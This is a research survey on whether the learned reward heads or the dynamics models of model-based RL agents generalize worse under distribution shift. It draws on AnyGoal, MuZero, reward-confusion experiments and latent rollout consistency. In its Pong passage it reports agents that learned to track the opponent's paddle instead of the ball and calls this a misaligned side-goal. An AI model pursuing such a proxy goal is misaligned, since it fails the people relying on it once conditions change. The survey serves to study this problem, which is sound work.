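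In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) obtained a useful reward from a small amount of human feedback. They first trained a world model on 600 recorded drives in a car-racing game, without any rewards. A person then drove ten episodes inside the world model, which took about five minutes. The researchers made 500 pairs of short clips from these episodes. For each pair, the person judged whether each clip was safe and, if both were, which was better. A reward model learned to give higher total rewards to the preferred clips, and a planner used both models to drive the car.

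The researchers repeated the procedure with world models trained on far fewer drives. With 25 drives, the model could barely recreate turns, but the car still performed surprisingly well. With 10, the car could hardly drive. Poor predictions of events clearly limited performance here, while the reward model still learned a useful objective from the human judgements. However, the person gave new judgements for each world model, so the experiment did not test one fixed reward model as the world model got worse.

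Some of the 500 judgements mattered more than others. When the researchers randomly changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which the car stayed on the road, the agent's performance fell only a little. Errors in pairs that included unsafe driving did much more damage, and once more than 15% of those answers were wrong, the agent no longer reliably avoided the grass. A few well-chosen labels can therefore improve a reward model more than many routine ones, so the number of labels per step is an incomplete measure of the reward data.

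Kazantzidis and colleagues also changed the game's colours after training. The car still drove well when either the road or the grass had a new colour, but its performance fell sharply when both did. They think the reward model had learned to associate grey with road and green with grass, so it still worked if one of those colours remained. This explanation is plausible and specific, but they measured how well the car drove, not the reward model's error. The encoder and the dynamics model hadn't been trained on the new colours either, and errors in either one could have caused the same bad driving.

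## How gaps and correlations in the data damage both parts

Scarce rewards put the reward head at a disadvantage. But even with plentiful data, both the reward head and the dynamics model can learn the wrong relationships if the data leave out some combinations of circumstances or if two features nearly always occur together.

### Familiar parts in missing combinations

A dataset can include every state and every action but not every combination of the two. Suppose the coin in the corridor is always on square 5, the agent starts on a random other square, and an expert steers it straight to the coin. The recordings include all eleven squares and both moves. But the agent always moves right from squares 0 to 4 and left from squares 6 to 10, so ten of the twenty possible pairs of starting square and move never occur.

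Two rules predict these recordings perfectly. One is that a step right adds 1 to the square number and a step left subtracts 1. The other is that the agent gets one square closer to square 5, whichever move it makes. A dynamics model that learned the second rule will predict that a step left from square 3 leads to square 4. If the coin is then moved to square 0, a planner that uses this model can't find a route to it, even with a perfect reward head.

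This is the habit-learning that Nam and colleagues warn about. In their notation, if a policy π collected the data, the recorded transitions follow

T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the true probability that action a leads from s to s′, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses a in state s. The integral averages over actions, so the result depends only on the state. A learned dynamics model D can degenerate into

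D(s′ | s, a) ≈ T^π(s′ | s)

Changing the action then no longer changes the prediction. Such a model must be wrong about some of the missing combinations, because two actions that lead to different places can't both match the same prediction. Testing it on more recordings of the same expert would not reveal these errors.

### What the AnyGoal benchmark found

AnyGoal, which Nam and colleagues released in October 2026, tests dynamics models on such missing combinations. It has eight variants of four widely used tasks:

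- In TwoRoom, an agent moves through a gap between two rooms. In the variant TR-Route, it follows a triangular route instead.
- In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. In Avoid-T it goes to a corner without touching the block, in Stack-T it lays the block across the target the opposite way round, and in Antigoal it pushes the block away from the target.
- In Insert-Peg, a robot arm puts a peg into a slot. In Avoid-Peg it moves without touching the peg, and in Extract-Peg it pulls the peg out.
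- In Cube, a robot arm picks up a cube and moves it. In Cube-Hop it moves without handling the cube, and in Cube-Diagonal it grips the cube by opposite edges.

TR-Route, Avoid-T, Avoid-Peg and Cube-Hop are free-space variants, which require movement but no handling of objects. The other four are contact-rich.

The researchers checked positions, angles and motor commands separately to confirm that each stayed within the range and the well-populated regions of the training data. They then trained five image-based models on the base tasks only. Three predict learned features of future images, and two generate the images themselves. To separate errors in predicting movement from errors in reading images, they also trained three predictors that receive the true state, such as the exact positions of the agent and the block.

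These tests use no reward head. The planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome is closest to a goal state that the researchers supply, so a failure with the true-state predictors can't come from a wrongly learned objective. The table gives the results for one true-state predictor, a transformer that uses the action to adjust each of its layers. The last column is its prediction error on the variant, over five environment steps, divided by its error on the base task.

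| Variant | Success on base task | Success on variant | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR-Route (free space) | 100% | 100% | 0.05 |
| Avoid-T (free space) | 93% | 100% | 1.2 |
| Avoid-Peg (free space) | 74% | 92% | 1.5 |
| Cube-Hop (free space) | 30% | 95% | 14 |
| Stack-T (contact) | 93% | 71% | 476 |
| Antigoal (contact) | 93% | 81% | 52 |
| Extract-Peg (contact) | 74% | 17% | 54 |
| Cube-Diagonal (contact) | 30% | 19% | 940 |

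With all three true-state predictors, planning success held steady or rose on the free-space variants and fell on every contact-rich one. Prediction error on the contact-rich variants often grew by one to three orders of magnitude. On Cube-Hop, however, two of the predictors made much larger errors than on the base task, although planning improved. Cube-Diagonal was also an exception, because the third predictor's error fell there, but its error on the base task was about a thousand times the others'. Some of the largest increases are also relative to a tiny error on the base task.

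Contact probably matters because it makes the effect of an action depend on the state. In free space, the next position is roughly the current position plus a displacement set by the action, so a model that has learned each action's displacement can apply it anywhere. When the agent touches a block, the same movement might slide the block, rotate it or slip past it, depending on where they meet, so a model that has learned the effect at one point of contact may not be able to predict it at another.

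The image-based models had the additional problem that familiar objects in a new arrangement can make an unfamiliar picture. LeWorldModel, which learns its encoder and dynamics model together, succeeded in 85% of Push-T attempts but only 27% of Avoid-T attempts. DINO-WM, whose encoder was pre-trained on other images, fell from 74% to 11%. A third model also learns to infer which action led from one hidden state to the next, which encourages it to represent what actions change. It kept 85% on Avoid-T but fell to 32% on Stack-T.

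To look for models that ignored the action, Nam and colleagues changed the action while holding the state fixed. They chose a set of nine alternative actions for each environment and computed

S(s) = average over a′ of ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖

where a is the recorded action, a′ is an alternative, and φ is the model's internal representation of its prediction. In the corridor, with predicted square numbers for φ and the two moves as the set of actions, a correct model would score 1 on any square away from the ends. The model that always predicts a step towards square 5 would score 0.

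Sensitivity was lower in states where the expert's goal strongly constrained its behaviour, such as those in Push-T where the expert nearly always approached the block. This fits the explanation that the models had partly learned the expert's habits. But the result is a correlation, and Nam and colleagues note that low sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean wrong predictions.

A dataset need not contain every combination for a model to generalize. Suppose each component of the next state depends on only a few inputs, the training data cover those inputs, and the model has learned the correct rule for each component with an error of at most εₖ. Nam and colleagues prove that the total error on a new combination is then at most

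√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_K²)

where K is the number of components. In the corridor, the agent's next square depends on its current square and its move, but not on the coin. After random wandering has covered every square and move, moving the coin creates no new input for that rule. The expert's recordings do not meet the conditions, because they lack half of the relevant pairs and leave the rule itself undetermined.

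### Models that contain the objective by design

In some agents, the objective affects what the dynamics model learns even if the data cover everything. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model of limited size should represent only what planning will use. Value-based planning relies on Bellman updates. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, the update is

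B[v](s) = E[r(s, a) + γv(s′)]

where E averages over the policy's actions and the states that follow. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

A value-equivalent model can predict the wrong next state and still produce correct value updates. Suppose a step that earns no immediate reward leads to room B, but the model predicts room A. If both rooms have a value of 5 and γ is 0.99, the true update and the model's update are both 4.95, so the error is harmless. If a new task makes room A worth 0 and room B worth 10, the same error makes the model's update 0 when it should be 9.9.

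Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains. For each square and move in the corridor, a dynamics model must supply eleven probabilities, one for each possible next square. These add up to 1, so ten are free. Requiring the right average under one value function generally leaves nine free. A single task therefore puts little constraint on the model's predictions of where the agent will end up, unless its value function happens to rule out the alternatives.

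This freedom can be useful because value-equivalent models can leave out aspects of the environment that don't matter for the task, as *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) explains. MuZero takes this approach. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that it trains only on reward, value and policy, so its transitions have no explicit target. What MuZero's dynamics model learns about the world therefore depends on what the task rewards, which makes it a poor stand-in for world knowledge in the third step of the inference.

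Anand and colleagues trained a separate decoder to turn MuZero's hidden states back into images of a maze game, which revealed some of what those states leave out. The hidden state recorded the character's position precisely for the current step, but not for predictions five steps ahead. A version that also learned to reconstruct images could predict the position across several steps. Reconstruction also raised the average score on new game layouts from 0.50 to 0.57, and training the model to predict its own future hidden states raised it to 0.64.

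After training on ten robot-arm tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts on those tasks but only 26.5% on unfamiliar ones. Training it to reconstruct its observations as well didn't help. Anand and colleagues suggest that the data were biased towards the training tasks and that the model may have over-represented features important to them. But the agent wasn't given the new tasks' reward functions, so we can't attribute the drop to its dynamics model alone.

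### MuZero and policies unlike its own

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested the learned model directly. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of h actions, they calculated the error as

|(r₁ + γr₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ) − (u₁ + γu₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹uₕ)|

where each r is the reward that would really follow and each u is the model's prediction.

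The model was accurate over short horizons for the policy that had collected its data, but its errors grew with the horizon. He and colleagues evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Errors tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. This effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because the test covered only five steps instead of ten.

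To test how much this mattered for planning, they made the policy head treat all actions alike, so that it no longer guided the search, and replaced the value head's estimates with random play inside the model. Search with the learned model then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search using the environment's true rules.

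Planning guided by the policy head did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though the improvement was much smaller than with the true rules. It gave no improvement in Breakout. The guidance seems to keep the search where the model is accurate. In Cart Pole, for instance, guided searches followed paths with smaller prediction errors than unguided ones. An agent can therefore play well even if its model has large gaps, because its policy avoids them. If a new objective required unusual actions, the policy would no longer keep the agent away from those gaps.

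The error measure doesn't separate the dynamics model's errors from the reward head's, since a badly predicted state can also cause a wrong reward prediction. He and colleagues also caution that their conclusions may not extend to agents whose training includes other losses, such as image reconstruction.

### Reward confusion

A similar problem can arise when an agent learns a reward function. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) considers a reward that depends on a feature z₁ but not on a feature z₂, in data where the two features nearly always occur together. A reward model trained on these data may learn to reward z₂, a mistake the paper calls reward confusion.

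Their reward models learn from comparisons between recorded runs. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to two runs, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If z₁ and z₂ always occur together, rewarding either one fits the recorded preferences equally well, as with the coin and the wall.

Chen and colleagues built six small grid-world tasks with such correlations. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and becomes still when it stops. In runs that go straight to the goal and stop there, still water is as good a sign of success as reaching the goal. In the other three tasks, the correlation is in the layout. For example, the goal is usually in one place, or the key the agent must fetch is usually yellow. About 90% of training levels follow the pattern, but at test the goal can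 be elsewhere and the key can be any colour.

They then trained policies to maximize the learned rewards, repeating each experiment five times. Performance depended mainly on how often the reward model had learned the wrong feature. In a water task with lava to avoid, the standard method had an average return of 8.70 (standard deviation 12.83). Their own method, which selects informative runs to compare and ranks them all, averaged 17.65 (standard deviation 1.97). The evidence for its advantage across the tasks is only moderate, since there were few repetitions, and every method did poorly on a task about finding the right door.

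In the water tasks, the training and test environments are identical, so the distribution shift comes from the policy. The policy can earn the learned reward by standing still anywhere, even though the recorded runs stopped at the goal. Similarly, a planner can expose a flaw in a dynamics model by considering moves that the expert never made.

The policies in these experiments trained in the real environment, so they had no learned dynamics model that could fail. AnyGoal's true-state tests used learned dynamics and a supplied goal. Both sets of experiments show that one part can go wrong when the other is correct, but neither compares the two parts under the same conditions.

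### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, the same correlation misled both a policy and a model of the game. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the two are usually at about the same height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that agents trained with PPO used the opponent's paddle, rather than the ball, to position their own. The agents scored well in the normal game, but when the researchers made the opponent invisible and left it playing, an agent failed to catch the ball.

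Researchers commonly explain such agents by highlighting the parts of the image that affect their choices. The highlighted areas for these agents included the ball and both paddles, which made their play look sensible. Delfosse and colleagues also built agents that choose actions from readable quantities, such as the distance between two objects. Removing the opponent's position from those distances corrected the problem, because the agent then had to use the ball.

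*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes another test, in which the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. The test is one of a collection of altered Atari games, most of them meant to be no harder than the originals. Every reinforcement-learning method tested lost performance across the altered games, unlike the people in the 128-participant study. One method still averaged above expert human scores despite its drop.

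Delfosse and colleagues treat the Pong result as a misaligned goal, in which the agent pursues a side-goal that matched the real one in training. Blüml and colleagues say that the agent uses the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is, which sounds more like a false belief. The agent's behaviour fits both descriptions, since it may be trying to line up with the opponent or to return a ball whose position it has misjudged.

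Correlations in the data can also cause errors where no goal is involved. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, used a program to search for equations that describe how the values in a game's memory change. From about 8,000 steps of a person playing Pong, it correctly found the variables for the ball's speed. But it also used the ball's vertical speed to predict how the opponent's paddle moves. The paddle actually moves down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. The program selected the simpler equation because the speeds of the ball and the paddle matched most of the time. Dillies and colleagues suggest changing the ball's speed in memory to check whether this directly changes the paddle's movement.

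### Whether one fault explains both failures

In each of these cases, two rules fit all or nearly all of the training data but disagree elsewhere. A dynamics model can learn either the effect of an action or the expert's habit, and a reward model can learn to reward either the goal or still water. In both models, the training loss favors the right rule little or not at all. The same statistical problem can therefore explain failures in both, and how designers collect data can determine which fails first.

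In the corridor, suppose the dynamics model reads the agent's square, the coin's square and the move, while the reward head reads only the agent's and coin's squares after the move. The table shows which wrong rules still fit the data.

| How designers collect the data | Dynamics model | Reward head |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's moves, coin always on square 5 | Can ignore the move | Can reward square 5 instead of the coin |
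| Some random moves, coin always on square 5 | Must use the move | Can reward square 5 instead of the coin |
| Expert's moves, coin on a random square | Can ignore the move and predict a step towards the coin | Must use the coin |
| Some random moves, coin on a random square | Must use the move | Must use the coin |

With the second dataset, the reward head would probably fail first when the coin moves to a new square. With the third, the dynamics model would probably fail first when the agent tries to walk away from the coin. Neither result would support a general conclusion about goals and knowledge.

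Some asymmetry may remain, because an agent can vary its own actions more easily than its surroundings. If it moves at random on 10% of steps, about half of those moves will go against the expert's habit, giving the dynamics model about 50 corrective examples in 1,000 steps. But its random moves will never put the coin on another square. Only the designers can do that, although the CoinRun results suggest that moving the coin in a small share of levels can help a lot.

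But this difference isn't always one between knowledge and goals. In the water tasks, an agent can stop away from the goal, producing a run with still water but no success, although someone must then judge that run. In Pong, an agent can't easily separate the opponent's movement from the ball's, even though the link between them is a fact about events.

Networks may also favour simpler rules, which could help one part more than the other. In free space, the true rule for movement is often simple, and the true-state predictors' success on AnyGoal's free-space variants suggests that they learned something close to it. In the original corridor, the wrong reward rule is simpler than the intended one, because rewarding arrival at square 10 requires only the agent's position, while rewarding contact with the coin also requires the coin's position. If intended rewards are usually more complicated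 than their rivals, reward heads would tend to generalize worse even with equally varied data. The experiments here don't show how often intended rewards are more complicated, and in Pong the wrong rule about events was the simpler one.

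## Why errors in different parts are hard to rank

Even if the dynamics model and the reward head learn from equally good data, finding out which fails first means comparing errors in different units. In the corridor, the dynamics model's error is a number of squares and the reward head's is an amount of reward. If the designers make the coin worth 100 instead of 10, a reward head with the same proportional errors has 100 times the squared error, while the dynamics model's error stays the same. In agents with a hidden state, the units of the dynamics error are arbitrary too. If the encoder doubles every number in the hidden state and the dynamics model's predictions double with them, the squared error quadruples even though the predictions are no worse.

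The errors also cover different lengths of time. Suppose a reward head overestimates every reward by 0.1 in a task that never ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, a value head trained on those predictions will be too high by 0.1 / (1 − 0.99), or 10, although the underlying mistake is the same. A dynamics model that predicts 98% of single steps correctly will get 30 in a row right only about 55% of the time if its errors are independent, so its apparent reliability depends on how far ahead researchers test it.

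### How the choice of limit decides the order

Suppose researchers test a hypothetical agent at increasing distances from its training situations and record the average size of each part's error.

| Shift | Dynamics error (squares) | Reward error (reward) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 4.0 |

They count the dynamics model as failed once its error exceeds 0.25 squares, which happens at shift 3. With a limit of 0.7, the reward head fails at shift 2, before the dynamics model. With a limit of 2, it fails at shift 4, after the dynamics model. The agent and the measurements are the same in both cases.

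Dividing each error by its training level removes the units, but the errors are still hard to rank. At shift 4, the dynamics error is 20 times its training level and the reward error is 8 times, so the dynamics model looks worse. If the dynamics model's training error had been 0.10 instead of 0.02, the same error at shift 4 would be only a fourfold increase, and the reward head would look worse. By this measure, a part that learned its training data very well is more likely to appear to fail.

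### Return lost as a common scale

A limit is less arbitrary if it marks the point where an error starts to cost the agent reward. This suggests measuring every part by the return lost because of its error:

loss from a part = J(agent with that part corrected) − J(agent as it is)

where J is the average true return. Both losses are then amounts of reward, whatever units the errors had. For a value head, researchers also have to state which policy the corrected values assume.

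How much return an error costs depends on how the agent plans. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, give a bound for planners like TD-MPC2, which add a value estimate to the end of a short plan. In the long run, the return lost is at most

2/(1 − γᴴ) × [C + p/2 + γᴴ(1 + γ²)/(1 − γ)² × ε]

where H is the number of steps in the plan, ε is the largest value error, and p is how far the planner falls short of the best plan. C is proportional to the largest error in the dynamics model's probabilities. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, lengthening the plan from one step to ten cuts the weight of a value error relative to a dynamics error from about 198 to about 19. The designers' choice of planning horizon can therefore change which part costs more.

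This bound leaves out reward errors. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes a term for them. A reward error of at most α per step contributes at most α(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ), or about 9.6α over ten steps.

Such bounds assume the worst case, and actual losses can be much smaller. Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its learned policy obtained. The estimates were too high by 15% for a simulated hopper standing, 231% for a dog trotting, and 2,159% for a humanoid running. TD-MPC2 performs poorly on many humanoid tasks, but it does well on some tasks despite large overestimates. One reason is that adding the same amount to every state's value doesn't change which of two equally long plans scores higher.

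Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-TTT*, came close to directly measuring how much errors in one part lower an agent's score. They changed the physics of four simulated tasks in two ways each, such as by delaying the motors' response, and kept the scoring the same. A frozen agent scored 0.267 out of 1 on average. They then let only the dynamics model keep learning for 500 episodes, with the encoder and reward head frozen. Its prediction error fell by 83% on average, and the best average score rose to 0.678. So errors in the dynamics model had lowered the score by roughly 0.4, while the frozen reward head still worked well enough to guide the planner. But this isn't evidence that dynamics models generalize worse, because changing the physics was bound to make the old dynamics model wrong, just as changing the task would make an old reward head wrong.

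### What lost return hides

How much an error in one part lowers the return can depend on how well the other parts work. In this example, the coin is on square 0, the agent starts on square 5, and the attempt ends at either end of the corridor. The learned dynamics model predicts the same next square for both moves, and the learned reward head predicts 0 everywhere. When all plans score the same, the planner moves at random. The table gives the average return for each combination of parts.

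| | Learned reward head | Correct reward head |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned dynamics model** | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| **Correct dynamics model** | 4.0 | 9.61 |

Correcting either part alone does not raise the return, so by the definition above neither error lowers it. But putting either faulty part into the fully correct agent lowers the return by 5.61, so each part seems responsible for the whole loss. Errors can also cancel. If the dynamics model swaps left and right and the reward head predicts more reward at the wall than at the coin, a planner that looks ten steps ahead plans a route to the wall but ends up at the coin. Correcting only one part would send it to the wall.

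Lost return also depends on whether the agent uses a part at all. A frozen Dreamer agent doesn't use its reward head to choose actions, so even the head's largest errors don't reduce return. Neither do a dynamics model's errors about actions that the planner doesn't evaluate.

A higher return doesn't show that a model has become more accurate. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) compares two ways of updating a dynamics model during a test with altered images, objects or physics. The first reduces the model's prediction error on recent steps. The second does this too, but also makes the model optimistic by adjusting it to predict that the planner's candidate plans will end closer to the goal. Across eight settings in which only the dynamics model changed, the first method raised the success rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The optimistic method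 raised it by 13.5 points, even though part of its training rewards favorable predictions regardless of their accuracy. Optimism can help because an agent that learns only from its own choices can remain wrong about actions it never takes, and optimism can lead it to try them.

### High reward from poor dynamics

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider developed a measure of the dynamics model alone, called latent rollout consistency (LRC). The encoder first converts the start of a recorded episode into a hidden state. The dynamics model then predicts H steps ahead from the recorded actions, without receiving any new observations. Finally, the encoder processes what really happened, and the researchers compare its output z with the prediction ẑ:

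LRC(H) = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

The sums run over all test episodes and all the numbers in the hidden state, and z̄ is the average of z over the episodes. Perfect prediction scores 100%, and always predicting the average scores 0. Doubling the hidden state leaves the score unchanged. To check that LRC is comparable between agents, the researchers also decoded the predictions into physical positions and velocities. LRC correlated fairly well with the accuracy of the decoded predictions (rank correlation ρ = 0.81), and better than plain distance between hidden states did (0.71). However, an encoder that discards most of its input can make the hidden state easy to predict, so a high LRC isn't enough by itself.

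The experiments covered three kinds of agent on three simple tasks. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn from reward. LeWorldModel (LeWM) learns only to predict, and a separate planner then uses it to reach a goal state. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright and balances it. In CartPole, it does this by moving a cart, and in Reacher, it brings the tip of a two-part arm to a target. One version of each agent received the exact physical state, and another received images.

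The agents trained on reward often scored highly despite poor predictions. The most striking case was a version of CartPole that gave agents a single image plus the true velocities. TD-MPC2 had an LRC of 5.0% at 30 steps but earned a reward of 865, nearly as much as the 878 it earned with the exact state. LeWM earned only 195, despite an LRC of 94.4%. Swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps, and LeWM has no value head to estimate what comes after its predictions end.

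To find out what TD-MPC2's heads contributed, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed its reward, value and policy heads and planned with its frozen dynamics model. A small added network decoded each predicted hidden state into physical quantities, and the planner minimized

cost = Σₕ Σ_d w_d (g(zₜ₊ₕ)_d − s*_d)²

where g is the decoder, s* is the goal state, such as a motionless upright pole, and w_d is the weight of each physical quantity d. The complete agent plans only three steps ahead. Without its heads, it did little better than random actions on Pendulum and CartPole at horizons of up to ten steps, so the researchers tried horizons of up to 75.

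| | Exact state, heads removed | Images, heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | about 900 | about 550 |
| CartPole | about 900 | about 400 |
| Reacher | about 950 | about 950 |

With the exact state and a long enough horizon, the dynamics model alone matched the complete agent's reward of about 900. With images instead of the exact state, reward on Pendulum and CartPole dropped sharply because prediction errors accumulated over the long plans. Reacher needs only one step of lookahead, so its dynamics model didn't have to predict far.

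The heads trained on the task therefore compensated for poor dynamics. If learned goals generalized worse than world knowledge, we would expect the reverse. A value head can compensate because it contains knowledge of where situations lead as well as an objective, so the planner doesn't need to predict as far ahead.

The test shows that a dynamics model can be poor before any shift occurs, while the heads work well enough to hide it. However, the test replaced the heads with a new cost function and a decoder, and the decoder may make mistakes on badly predicted hidden states. It also used the tasks on which the agents had trained, so it doesn't show which part would degrade first in unfamiliar situations.

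In one large TD-MPC2 agent trained on 30 tasks from exact states, reward and LRC at 30 steps were uncorrelated across tasks (ρ = −0.11, p = 0.56). The agent earned nearly the maximum reward on most walking tasks with an LRC close to zero. Thirty tasks are too few to rule out a weak relationship, and tasks with more physical variables tended to have lower LRC. But the result makes it hard to defend any single LRC value as the point where a dynamics model stops being useful.

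### Prediction error and failed plans

One way to look for such a limit within a single task is to check whether plans fail when prediction error is high. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) did this for LeWM and a similar model, PLDM, in the block-pushing task Push-T. It reports 256 trials in each of four settings: expert recordings used in training, new expert recordings, recordings of random actions, and random actions with altered colours, shapes, sizes and backgrounds.

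Prediction error rose as the settings differed more from training. But within each setting, even under the strongest shift, the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so a researcher could not have reliably told from prediction error alone which plans would work.

This is plausible because a planner can tolerate large errors that leave a good plan ranked first, while a tiny error about where the agent touches the block can ruin the plan. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They found that a model's accuracy at predicting the next step doesn't always correlate with how well the agent performs. Murphy gives the example of a model with limited capacity that predicts the background of an image well but neglects a small moving object. In Nam and colleagues' two-room task, image-based models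 even predicted the new route better but planned worse.

It is hard to rank parts of an agent by which one fails at a smaller shift, because a change that greatly affects one model can barely affect another, as Maes and colleagues' other results show. On the random-action recordings, LeWM and PLDM both succeeded in 50.8% of trials when nothing else changed. A new background colour cut both to 6%. A new shape for the agent cut LeWM to 26% but left PLDM at 52%. Two parts of one agent may differ in the same way. If the reward head fails when colours change and the dynamics model fails when shapes change, which part fails at the smaller shift depends on which change researchers count as smaller.

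### One encoder behind every head

When all the parts read the same hidden state, a head's error may come from the encoder that produces that state. The encoder also supplies the dynamics model's target, whereas the reward head's target comes from the environment. As a result, some encoder faults don't appear in the dynamics error.

Suppose the corridor agent's hidden state consists of the agent's square and the coin's square, and new lighting makes the encoder encode the coin as being on square 10 wherever it really is. The dynamics model predicts that the coin will stay on square 10, and the next encoding matches, so the dynamics model's measured error is 0. The reward head has correctly learned that touching the coin gives a reward, but it now predicts a reward of 10 at the wall and none at the real coin. The reward head therefore appears to have failed first, although the only fault is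 in the encoder.

A different encoder fault gives the opposite order. Suppose the encoder is equally likely to report the agent's position correctly, one square too low or one square too high, independently at every step. Away from the ends, a dynamics model that uses the correct rule has a mean squared error of 4/3, because both its input and its target are noisy. The reward head still predicts correctly except near the coin.

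Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider produced the second pattern on CartPole by adding noise to the encoder of an agent whose planner used the true simulator. LRC collapsed, while reward could stay high. Encoder faults also explain part of the poor LRC in their image-based agents, whose hidden states recorded positions well but velocities less accurately. Supplying the true velocities along with three images raised TD-MPC2's LRC on CartPole at ten steps from 29.6% to 80.8%. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the encoder, after pairing different encoders with different dynamics models. Deliberate attacks affected every dynamics model paired with the ordinary encoder and none paired with a more robust one, as measured in the hidden state.

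*The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a result that resembles the first pattern. It compares DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 agents given frozen encoders, most of them pre-trained on unrelated images, with agents that learned their own encoders. On 200 recorded pendulum trajectories, both groups had similar dynamics errors, but reward errors were generally larger with the pre-trained encoders.

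Many of the pre-trained encoders placed states with high and low reward close together, which made it hard for any reward head to tell them apart. The dynamics model only had to predict what the encoder kept, so the missing information didn't increase its error. Someone who saw only these errors might therefore conclude that the agents had learned the world better than the objective.

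## Tests that could tell the explanations apart

The asymmetry thesis could explain why an agent's reward head would fail before its dynamics model, but so could scarce rewards, gaps in the data or faults in a shared encoder. Such a failure supports the thesis only to the extent that we would expect it less often if the thesis were false.

Bayes' rule gives the amount. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that the thesis is as likely to be true as false before we look. If it is true, the reward head fails first with probability 0.9. If it is false, the other causes still produce the same pattern with probability 0.8. Once we have seen the pattern, the probability of the thesis is

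0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

so we have learned almost nothing. Now suppose that researchers remove the other causes as well as they can. The reward head might then still fail first with probability 0.7 if the thesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. Seeing it fail would raise the probability from 50% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or 78%. If the pattern disappeared instead, the probability would fall to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.8), or 27%. Both of these calculations start from even odds again, not from 53%, because the controlled result is a better version of the same evidence and we shouldn't count it twice.

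*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) calls for testing the dynamics and reward parts separately. These tests only establish the pattern, so researchers also have to change one possible cause at a time to explain it.

### What each explanation predicts

The general arguments for the thesis mostly concern what corrects a system after training, so they don't directly imply anything about a frozen reward head. A version of the thesis that does apply would be that a predictor of what is rewarded loses more accuracy under distribution shift than a predictor of what happens, when both have the same inputs and equally informative data.

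In the table below, the "gap" is how much more accuracy the reward head loses under a shift than the dynamics model does. Each error is divided by the normal spread of the quantity being predicted. This doesn't make the two errors fully comparable, so the useful evidence is whether the gap changes when the experiment changes.

| Experimental change | Asymmetry thesis | Sparse supervision | Poor coverage | Encoder fault |
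|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the supervision of both parts | Gap remains | Gap closes | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Add a goal-neutral control head | Reward head loses more than control head | Both lose equally | Both lose equally if their data have the same gaps | Both lose equally if the encoder drops both cues |
| Equalize coverage, with the number of rewards fixed | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap closes | Gap remains |
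| Break a correlation that affects only reward | Reward head recovers partly | Little change | Reward head recovers | Little change |
| Break a correlation that affects only dynamics | Dynamics model recovers more easily than reward head did | Little change | Dynamics model recovers as easily as reward head did | Little change |
| Increase data and model size | Reward error falls more slowly | Reward error is higher but falls equally fast | Errors level off until new data fill the gaps | Reward error levels off until the encoder improves |
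| Give both parts the true state | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap closes |

Several causes can operate at once, so a real result may lie between two cells.

The test in the last row checks most directly for an encoder fault, and Nam and colleagues have already run it for dynamics with their true-state predictors. A less drastic test changes the representation but keeps the task the same. In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026), reward models trained on labelled examples tended to overfit surface patterns of their training domain. With no training of its own, a method that described each state as a set of objects with attributes, and scored progress by similarity to the goal, generalized better than models trained on a single domain. Some of a reward predictor's weakness in new domains can therefore come from how it represents states.

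Researchers should also keep the encoder frozen while they alter a head. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), the video model and the reward head shared a main network, and removing the reward head reduced the visual alignment of the predicted videos by about 30%. In such a model, any change to reward training also changes the dynamics model.

### How the choice of shift can decide the result

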